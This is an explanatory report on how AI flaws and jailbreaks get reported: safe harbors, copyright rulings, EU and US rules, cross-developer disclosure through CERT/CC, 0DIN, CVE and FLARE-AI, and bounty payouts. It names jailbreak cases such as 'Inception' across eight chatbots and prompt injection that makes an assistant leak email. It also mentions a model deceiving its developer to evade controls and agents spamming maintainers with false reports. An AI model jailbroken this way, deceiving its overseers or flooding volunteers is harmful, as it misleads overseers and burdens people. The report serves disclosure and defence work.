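Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two promises. One is a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue anyone for good-faith research done under its disclosure policy. The company would treat the testing as authorized under the computer misuse law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of use that conflicted with the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

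Under a technical safe harbor, an AI company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would also offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

In return, researchers would follow rules much like those of a bug bounty and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Both promises would cover every kind of output the usage policy forbids, so a study of hate speech would have the same protection as a study of data leaks.

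The legal promise guards fairly well against criminals who claim to be researchers, because a court can examine afterwards what the person did, and anyone who broke the rules would lose the protection. Protecting researchers from account bans is more difficult, because a company has to react while someone is asking for bomb-making instructions, and a researcher's messages may look the same as a terrorist's.

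Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access keys they issue. The University of Michigan has already played this role for research on Meta's social media data. The arrangement would suit academics, but unaffiliated hobbyists would have to rely on the appeals process, which helps only after a ban.

The value of a safe harbor also depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, so a researcher with an embarrassing finding could hardly rely on their protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, but did not make fully clear which activities qualified. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*,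 still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

### The copyright exemption that researchers didn't get

Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201, which the office considers granting every three years. One petitioner wanted the exemption to cover research on bias in generative AI, and supporters widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which also covered harmful and infringing output.

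In October 2024 the Office recommended refusing it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the research probably did not violate Section 1201 in the first place, and an exemption would not stop companies from closing accounts. The Office reached this view by examining three barriers that researchers had described:

- Accounts. Logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the researcher opened a new account after a ban or intended to break the terms of use. Most district courts that have considered the point agree. Hacking the login system could be a violation.
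- Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A script that waits before trying again is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
- Safeguards, including filters, hidden instructions and training that teaches a model to refuse. These don't control access to a copyrighted work, because an almost infinite variety of prompts gets through them. The Office saw no evidence that a system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other.

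The Office found that if the research raised a copyright question, all four factors in the fair use test would favor the researchers. But it could not grant the research an exemption from the ban, because the ban did not apply to it. The Office also quoted Longpre and colleagues' own observation that legal safe harbors do not prevent account suspensions.

The Copyright Office's refusal to grant an exemption still partly helped researchers, as the title of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* suggests. A researcher whom a company accuses of circumvention can now cite the Office's reasoning. That reasoning does not guarantee protection, because courts do not have to follow it and the Office based it on what it called a thin record. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, supported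 an exemption because it believed that certain prompts could count as circumvention, according to the Federal Register (2024).

The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted the refusal. The Librarian called Section 1201 "ill-suited" to fundamental policy questions about new technologies and urged Congress to take up the issue. The current exemptions last three years, so researchers can try again in the next round.

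### HackerOne's standard promise

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbor for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorized, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of use. They also agree to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized work.

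According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the promise covers attempts to bypass safety measures and tests for unintended output. This goes further than the Justice Department's policy. Under the promise, a company should not decide alone that someone acted in bad faith, and it may not withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established best practices.

Companies have to opt in to this AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne's older one, which covers conventional security research, is on by default in every new program. The AI version also applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a shop adopted it for a chatbot built on another company's model, the shop's promise not to sue researchers for jailbreaking the chatbot would not bind the model's developer.

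Adopting the safe harbor does not change a program's scope, so a company can protect people who report jailbreaks and still pay them nothing. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account suspensions. The exemption from the terms of use might prevent some suspensions, but Longpre and colleagues asked for a separate promise about them because the threat of a ban can deter researchers even when a lawsuit is unlikely.

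Safe harbors are much more common among companies that have thought about AI reports. In their survey of vendors' disclosure policies, Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that do not. These percentages correspond to about 32 of 48 policies and 22 of 120. Counting the 96 vendors with no policy, only about a fifth of all 264 offered any safe harbor:

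(32 + 22) ÷ 264 ≈ 20%

Mentioning AI probably doesn't cause a company to add the clause, since policies that mention AI are also more complete in most other respects. The 67% figure also doesn't measure how many companies protect research on model behavior, because a policy can list its chatbot as in scope and still limit the safe harbor to conventional security testing. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. A researcher who tests for bias may not be sure of meeting that condition.

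Many policies also leave researchers to work out which laws apply. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the policies that don't mention AI required researchers to comply with the law, but three-quarters of those named no particular law or regulation.

### Child sexual abuse material

Companies cannot waive criminal law, which matters most for child sexual abuse material. To prove that an image generator can produce such material, a tester might have to produce it, which is generally a crime in the United States even when the image is synthetic. Wanting to make a model safer is not a general defense. US federal law usually requires that a person know what they have, although specialists often discuss the testers' problem as one of "strict liability".

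Federal law does not protect companies or researchers who run such tests, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing, but these exemptions do not protect against federal charges.

Testers can try to work around the problem. The child safety nonprofit Thorn suggests treating a model as capable of producing sexual images of children if it can produce both children and nude adults, so that nobody has to make the illegal combination. But testing only for each separately could miss what a model can do, and removing one of the two from the training data may not make a model safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about early results from a related experiment with harmless images. Her team filtered out about 94% of the training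 data for a concept such as pictures of children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for testers. The Justice Department could also publish a letter of reassurance, or the president could issue an order, but a later administration could withdraw either. One risk is that offenders would pose as safety staff. Limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, as Pfefferkorn suggests, would reduce that risk but leave out independent researchers.

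Britain uses a system of authorization. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create such images will carry up to five years in prison. The act has defenses for the investigation of crime, the security services and the communications regulator Ofcom, but none for researchers in general. The offense was not yet in force in August 2026.

A minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organizations faced "significant legal jeopardy" when testing models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government added a "Technology Testing Defence", which also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that the defence lets a minister permit chosen organizations to possess image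 generators for purposes such as testing. An official UK Parliament memorandum adds that regulations will set out the defenses for authorized people. A hobbyist who tested a generator before seeking permission would probably have no protection.

Reporting forms include little guidance on any of this. In their 2026 review of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, Longpre and colleagues found only one with guidance on child sexual abuse material. The omission is dangerous because most programs ask for a demonstration of the flaw, and someone who attaches an illegal image as evidence may commit a further offense by sending it.

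### What Europe asks of companies

The White House commitments were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Europe has come closest to regulating outside reports.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes a way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, according to a statement by its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the act's duties, including reporting serious incidents to the authorities, apply whether or not a developer signs.

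The code mentions bug bounties in two places. One concerns conventional security, such as preventing the theft of model weights. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that signatories should use competitive bug bounties to test the integrity of network software as part of their security checks. They may substitute another measure that achieves the same aim.

The code also lists bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels as examples of how a company might monitor a model after release. Such monitoring could cover unsafe behavior, but signatories only have to consider the examples. HackerOne, which sells bounty services, commented on the drafts and says in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that the final text reflects many of its recommendations.

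The code does more for researchers through a limited safe harbor. Signatories agree to give selected independent evaluators free access to their models, and not to retaliate by legal or technical means over the evaluators' findings. The evaluators must follow rules on matters such as privacy and public safety. A company can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. The safe harbor combines both promises that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but the company chooses who receives them.

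The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers software and connected devices in general. From December 2027, manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for vulnerability reports, but they do not have to pay for reports. Since September 2026, they have also had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

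The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover every chatbot or every chatbot flaw. It applies to products such as apps and to the remote services those products need, but a chatbot that people use only through a website may fall outside it. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw that lets a hidden instruction make an assistant leak email should qualify, but a chatbot's tendency to give worse advice to one ethnic group probably would not.

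### What the American states ask

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state must also give the public a way to report such incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, but developers have no duty to reward anyone who reports one.

Most of the incidents the law defines involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. If a researcher gets a working nerve agent recipe from a model but doesn't use it, the finding is dangerous but not clearly an incident. One category, which requires no attacker or injury, comes closer to the "unsafe behaviors" of the 2023 pledge. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

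SB 53 also requires developers, when they release a new model, to publish a way for people to contact them. An email address would probably be enough, and the law does not require developers to reply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit may find flaws that a bounty would miss, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to report the flaws they find.

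| Rule | Must the company accept outside reports? | Must it pay for them? | Must it report its own incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Reporting channels are one suggested method | No, but it recommends bounties for network security | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for security vulnerabilities, from December 2027 | No | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Must publish a contact, but public incident reports go to the state | No | Yes, within 15 days |
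| New York RAISE Act | No known duty | No known duty | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | No known duty | No known duty | Similar to New York |

### Has the pledge expired?

A company could argue that it has, because the eight commitments, taken together, deal with testing, security and public reporting, and the new laws cover many of the same subjects. The pledge does not say that each commitment lasts until a law replaces that particular one.

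The argument is weak for the fourth commitment, because a law that makes developers report their own disasters does not replace a reward for outsiders who find problems before anyone gets hurt. If companies could drop the reward because of such a law, the clause would create the kind of gap it was supposed to prevent.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require roughly the reporting mechanism described in the White House fact sheet, at least for security vulnerabilities in products sold in Europe. But in the full text of the pledge, companies promised to offer rewards or include AI in a bounty program, and no law on this list requires either.

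Congress may add a national rule. PYMNTS describes a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte and a narrower proposal for a separate reporting law. The draft bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, so it too mainly concerns what companies tell the government about their own systems.

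## Where should a report go when a flaw affects several developers?

No single organization receives reports for every AI developer, so a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models usually has to report it to each of them. Suppose a jailbreak gets instructions for a biological weapon out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic handle such jailbreaks mainly through private bounties, Google points people to a feedback button, and Meta excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. The researcher has to learn four sets of rules, and any company that isn't told about the jailbreak remains vulnerable to it.

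Longpre and colleagues report that AI researchers have repeatedly asked them where to send a flaw that affects several developers, and that the answer was often to fill in several forms, each with different questions. Notifying a dozen organizations this way could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the first company to receive a report is unlikely to pass it on.

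The researcher may not be free to report the flaw to other developers either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the non-disclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties don't clearly allow participants to tell another developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Researchers who want to warn every affected developer should therefore read the terms before joining a program.

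### Two jailbreaks on eight services

Software security already has organizations that contact many companies about one weakness. CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988 and did it for two jailbreaks in 2025. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) names eight affected services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. One jailbreak, called "Inception", worked on all eight, and a second, from a different person, worked on all but Meta AI. Both needed almost no rewording between services.

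CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, Meta on March 18, and X, for Grok, on April 8. It published its note on April 25. Most of the companies had 50 days to respond, but X had only 17.

CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but more dangerous because they worked on so many services. A company that looked only at its own chatbot could reasonably have given such a report the lowest priority.

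A coordinator can tell every affected company about a flaw, but it can't make them respond. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but it published only DeepSeek's statement and listed the other six companies as not having replied. DeepSeek called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability.

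### What the databases accept

CERT/CC accepts reports of vulnerabilities in any company's systems, and the 2025 case shows that it will handle at least some jailbreaks. Three other organizations take reports about any developer's AI, but each handles the reports differently.

The AI Incident Database collects AI failures reported in the news. It is useful for learning from past harm but is the wrong place to first report an unpublished jailbreak. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public catalog that sorts problems under security, ethics and performance, so a report about bias fits there. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither database had a process for coordinated disclosure or a way for developers to dispute an entry.

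0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI, pays for flaws in other companies' models and then coordinates with those companies. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, $2,500 for escaping the sandbox in which a model runs code, and $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. OpenAI offers far more for a universal jailbreak, $50,000, but 0DIN also pays for flaws in models whose developers pay nothing.

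An older version of the policy recommended that researchers first send 0DIN a short summary and a list of the affected models. 0DIN promised to tell them within three business days whether the flaw was in scope and what reward it might earn. Researchers could then decide whether to share the details, a choice most bounties don't offer.

| Organization | What it accepts, according to Longpre and colleagues | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
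|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | No |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and previously reported incidents | 9 | No |

### CVE numbers for hosted models

In the CVE catalog of software vulnerabilities, by contrast, authorized organizations assign CVE numbers, each within an agreed scope. These organizations include software companies, coordinators and bounty platforms. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on August 25, 2026, and define a vulnerability partly as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This is close to Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw, but it covers only security.

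Under the rules, a behavior with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and a way around "inherently imperfect detection" normally should not either. A classifier that screens a chatbot's conversations for weapons questions seems to be that kind of detection, so most jailbreaks would probably not qualify for a number. A specific vulnerability in how a company built its safeguard is an exception.

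Under the rules, if a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, the numbering organizations should agree. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore probably get numbers for jailbreaks of their own models if they wanted them.

A CVE number is most useful when customers have to install a fix themselves, because it lets them check whether their version is affected. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer updates it for everyone. Cattell and colleagues add that outsiders cannot reproduce the problem after the fix. They found that CVE numbers for hosted services were rare, but Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak even though customers had nothing to install.

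A CVE number can still help when a flaw affects several developers, because it gives everyone the same name for the problem and leaves a public record of it. But the same jailbreak might need several numbers. Under the CVE rules, organizations deciding whether to count problems separately should consider whether each can be fixed independently, and OpenAI can block a jailbreak without Google's help. CERT/CC's note on the 2025 jailbreaks lists no CVE number, and the companies could coordinate without one.

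Past decisions about which machine learning flaws get CVE numbers are hard to reconcile. Cattell and colleagues describe an attack on Proofpoint's email filter that got one. The attacker needed a large collection of scored messages to build a copy of the model. CERT/CC published a note about a weakness that researchers found in Cylance's malware detector, but that flaw got no CVE number.

The CVE program's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. The group told the CVE Board that most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models. This view is close to NVIDIA's and would leave most jailbreaks without CVE numbers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wants AI companies to play a larger part in the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

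### Coordinated flaw disclosure and its first test

In February 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process for AI called coordinated flaw disclosure. A researcher would submit sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that these outputs violate the developer's published description of the model. The developer would check whether the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behavior is a violation. If the developer rejected the report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel. Accepted reports would go into a public catalog called Common Flaws and Exposures, modeled on CVE.

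This process works less well when several developers share a flaw, because the researcher would have to make a different case to each company. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's detailed model card for Llama 2 with the sparse card for Mistral's base model, which Mistral intended for others to build on.

The bounty event at DEF CON in August 2024 was the first practical test. The organizers had three months to prepare and combined four existing software tools. Participants attacked the OLMo model through a system that recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit one bad answer and hide a hundred harmless ones. Participants discussed their reports with the judges in person and through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, and volunteers helped them argue their cases.

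McGregor and colleagues concluded that the software would not have been enough without this personal help. For an online version, they recommend that organizers:

- track each participant's record, because spot checks found reports that the data did not support
- let participants label answers by hand as safe or unsafe, since automatic scoring caused more confusion than it removed
- publish examples of successful reports, and perhaps of failed ones
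- record the flaws in a public database

The event tested only part of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues describe the judges as an independent panel, but McGregor and colleagues write that they came from OLMo's developer and its partner in safety assessment, the UL Research Institutes. Only one developer took part, and its staff sat in the same room as the participants. The event is therefore good evidence about how to write and judge reports, but almost none about how to get rival companies to act on the same report.

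At a workshop on outside evaluation of AI, also held in 2024, participants called for standard reports, disclosure programs at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The workshop led to the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues.

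*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a coordination center that sends flaw reports to subscribers by tag. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to those about effects on cybersecurity. Researchers could then report a flaw without knowing who should hear about it, as long as they described it correctly.

### What FLARE-AI found

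FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to build such a system. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and 14 were academics.

Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organizations. Those eight include the bounty programs of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but a company can have a process for contacting affected parties without telling its competitors about a flaw. OpenAI's bounty form has seven fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, has 53.

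Longpre and colleagues identified five problems:

- **Finding the right channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.
- **Unclear scope.** OpenAI has several channels that may cover the same problem. The systems also use different categories of harm, so a report written for one doesn't easily fit another.
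- **Missing details.** To reproduce a flaw, a developer needs to know the model, its version, and whether the person used the website, a direct programming connection or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name.
- **Little coordination.** Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the flaw is already public or soon will be, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first.
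- **Illegal material.** Few systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material.

These problems exist partly because the people who report flaws wanted short forms, while the organizations that receive the reports wanted more detail.

### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities.

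The other two answers determine the type of report. For the jailbreak on four chatbots, the researcher would answer that it has caused no harm yet but that a malicious person could use it. That makes it a vulnerability report, which includes questions about attackers. If no attacker could use the flaw, it would be a hazard report, with different questions. Flaws that have already caused harm are filed as incident reports, with a separate type for security incidents.

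The researcher then selects the affected systems and can leave contact details if they wish. The form displays those systems' usage policies to help the researcher identify which rule the model's behavior may break. An early version called this part "policy violations", but people worried that it sounded as if the reporter were confessing, so it became "potential policy violations".

Later questions on the form cover the harm, the evidence and any plans to publish. There are separate questions about how serious the problem is for one person and for society. Academics had pointed out that subtle misinformation or flattery might do little harm to any one user but a lot across millions. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest path through the form has 30.

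In the last step, the researcher downloads the report and chooses the recipients. FLARE-AI suggests the developers of the affected systems, along with suitable coordinators and databases. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can sort it automatically or convert it to their own categories. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default.

Most of this delivery system was not yet working when Zhu and colleagues released the demonstration version on July 1, 2026. That version sent reports only to "a few organizations" (unnamed) that had agreed to receive them. For other recipients, it produced a list and a file that researchers had to send themselves.

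CERT/CC is the only recipient with a clear role. Carnegie Mellon University says that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC specialists review each report and contact the affected companies if they think it is justified. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, but none has publicly promised to act on reports sent through it.

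There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on the number of reports and the speed of triage to future research. FLARE-AI also pays nothing, so a researcher who wants a reward still has to go through a bounty program.

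Two other projects from the summer of 2026 sound similar but have different purposes. The Linux Foundation's SAFE platform is for sharing AI incidents and near misses so the whole industry can learn from them, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*. The US government's "Gold Eagle" clearinghouse handles software flaws that AI discovers, according to Hale (2026) in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*. It is not meant for flaws in AI models.

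### The risk of telling too many people

Every additional recipient is another place from which an unfixed jailbreak could leak. Suppose each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the method before the companies can block it. With three recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. With twelve, it is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22

or about 22%. The 2% is only an illustration, but the risk clearly grows with the length of the list.

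This is a good reason to limit who gets the full method, but not to tell only one company. An incident database can record that a jailbreak exists without having a working prompt. FLARE-AI is designed to give developers the technical details and incident databases only public information. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports creates a target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports, but it cannot control how well recipients protect their copies.

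When 0DIN published *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "API System Instructions" Tactic*, it gave the public a summary and paying customers the full prompts. Customers can use the prompts to test their own defenses, but selling the prompts also gives more people a working jailbreak method.

Not telling a developer about a flaw also has risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. If jailbreaks are that easy to find, withholding a warning from a company does little to protect it.

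### Why companies may resist

Companies have reasons to dislike shared reports. A report that goes to every developer reveals each one's weaknesses to its rivals. It also creates a record that the company knew about a danger, which a plaintiff could later use to prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability is why some researchers' reports go unanswered. Their evidence is indirect. They mention that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it.

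Some objections are more practical. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports, with small changes to a prompt, could overwhelm the system. Making reports easy to send to many developers would make this worse, because one poor report could take up the time of a dozen triage teams. Smaller developers might also struggle to make their systems work with FLARE-AI's format.

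Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would address several of these problems. It would check submitters' identities, grade every jailbreak on the same scale, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would pay for the rewards and have a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each developer took to fix them. CERT/CC already does some of this work, but it doesn't pay researchers.

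The largest developers do accept sharing among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind exchange information, so a jailbreak reported to one could in principle reach the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement, because outsiders currently can't tell.

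## Do bounties work, and can they cope with AI-written reports?

Bounties have found real flaws in AI products, but companies publish too little to show how many flaws the bounties miss. Google's figures, the most detailed, show AI rewards growing quickly from a very small base. Reports written with AI have overwhelmed several bounties for conventional software, whose organizers have stopped paying, cut rewards or restricted who can take part. There is little evidence so far that bounties for AI products have been overwhelmed in the same way.

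### What the companies have paid

In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received more than 150 reports and paid over $55,000, according to Google (2025). One in six reports led to key improvements, which works out to about 25 improvements at roughly $2,200 each, not counting staff time spent on all the reports. Google also paid more than $87,000 for 35 reports from a live hacking event for language-model products.

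By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products, as SecurityWeek reported. Over two years, that is about $215,000 a year, or roughly 2% of the $11.8 million it paid across all its programs in 2024. The $430,000 probably leaves out some of the money from live events. Google awarded over $400,000 at one invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025, and together with the earlier amounts this comes to more than the reported total:

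$55,000 + $87,000 + $400,000 = $542,000

The 2% figure is also out of date. In 2025 Google paid over $890,000 for AI flaws, about 5% of a record $17.1 million in bug bounty rewards, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*.

| Google program | Paid in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $3.7 million | 22% |
| Cloud | $3.5 million | 20% |
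| Android and Google devices | $2.9 million | 17% |
| AI | $890,000 | 5% |
| Abuse, excluding AI | $482,000 | 3% |
| Open source | $327,000 | 2% |

Heise's *Google* says $390,000 of the AI money came from the separate program Google opened in October 2025, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000. Either amount is large for less than three months. The new program's clearer rules and higher rewards may have attracted more work, though some of the money could also have gone to reports already waiting.

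Microsoft spends more than Google on bounties overall, but its totals don't separate AI from other products. It paid $17 million to 344 researchers in one year, and they helped it resolve more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities (Microsoft, 2025). From July 2025 to June 2026 it paid over $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports, or about $7,900 per report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The closest thing to an AI figure comes from Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2026*, which covers a live event that included the workplace version of Copilot. Participants earned $2.3 million and helped fix more than 80 serious vulnerabilities in cloud and AI products, which Microsoft counted together.

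Only a rough estimate of OpenAI's total payout is possible. OpenAI had rewarded 409 security reports by March 2026, and its recent average reward was about $591. At that average, the total would be around $242,000. The real total is probably higher, because the average in the program's first days was more than twice as large.

### What payouts can't show

Anthropic paid four teams $55,000 for beating its classifiers in one week of February 2025, about as much as Google paid for AI reports in a year. The two companies rewarded different kinds of findings at different rates. Payout totals mostly reflect such choices, so this comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's product was weaker.

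Totals also rise when a company widens its scope. Microsoft began to reward some flaws in open-source and third-party code that its bounties had excluded. This led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Those awards could account for about a quarter of the increase in Microsoft's total from $17 million to $20 million.

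A drop in reports is just as ambiguous. In 2024, reports to Google's Android programs fell by 8%, while critical and high-severity vulnerabilities rose by 2%. Google took this as a sign of success because researchers told it that Android had become harder to attack. But reports would also fall if researchers moved to better-paid targets.

More important, no payout total includes the flaws that people sold, kept to themselves or never found, and a payment doesn't prove that the company fixed anything. Google didn't define a "key improvement" or explain what happened to the other five-sixths of its AI reports. Google also excludes content issues from its bounty, so its $890,000 doesn't show how well outsiders can get harmful answers corrected, although many public incidents involve such answers.

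The best evidence that a bounty works would cover both effort and results. Anthropic published such figures for its early jailbreak tests, which makes them more informative than Google's or Microsoft's totals, even though the sums were much smaller.

### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Besides money for rewards, a bounty program needs people to read each report, try to reproduce the problem and answer the sender. This work has grown quickly since people began using language models to write reports.

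The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that is built into phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, started its bounty in April 2019, and it received 477 reports over the first five and a half years. Of these, 73 described real vulnerabilities, 92 ordinary bugs and 311 neither. The useless reports did little damage because the team could usually dismiss them in minutes.

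Language models made useless reports longer and more convincing. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) shows the share of curl reports that identified vulnerabilities falling from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

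If three people spend an hour each on each report, the team spends 20 person-hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports are valid (3 ÷ 0.15), and 60 when 5% are valid (3 ÷ 0.05).

Curl's average reward was $1,220, so a report with a 5% chance of success was worth about $61 to its sender, and one with a 1% chance about $12. Hardly anyone would spend a day writing a report for $12. But if a model can produce one in a few minutes, sending a hundred is a reasonable way to make money, because the team has to do the work of checking them.

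Stenberg tried several ways to discourage this. According to LWN, a form that required people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public ridicule helped only a little. He also considered charging a fee for each report, which would have directly changed the financial incentive to submit them. He decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would deter some people with genuine findings.

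Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. By then the bounty had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, most of it paid by an outside fund. Stenberg acknowledged that curl had been unusually badly affected. HackerOne's data showed that reports to other open-source projects that pay bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had not meaningfully increased over the previous year.

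In March 2026, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* described autonomous agents flooding volunteer maintainers with vague reports. Reports to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks that month, and most of them were false, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*.

### Programs that closed or changed

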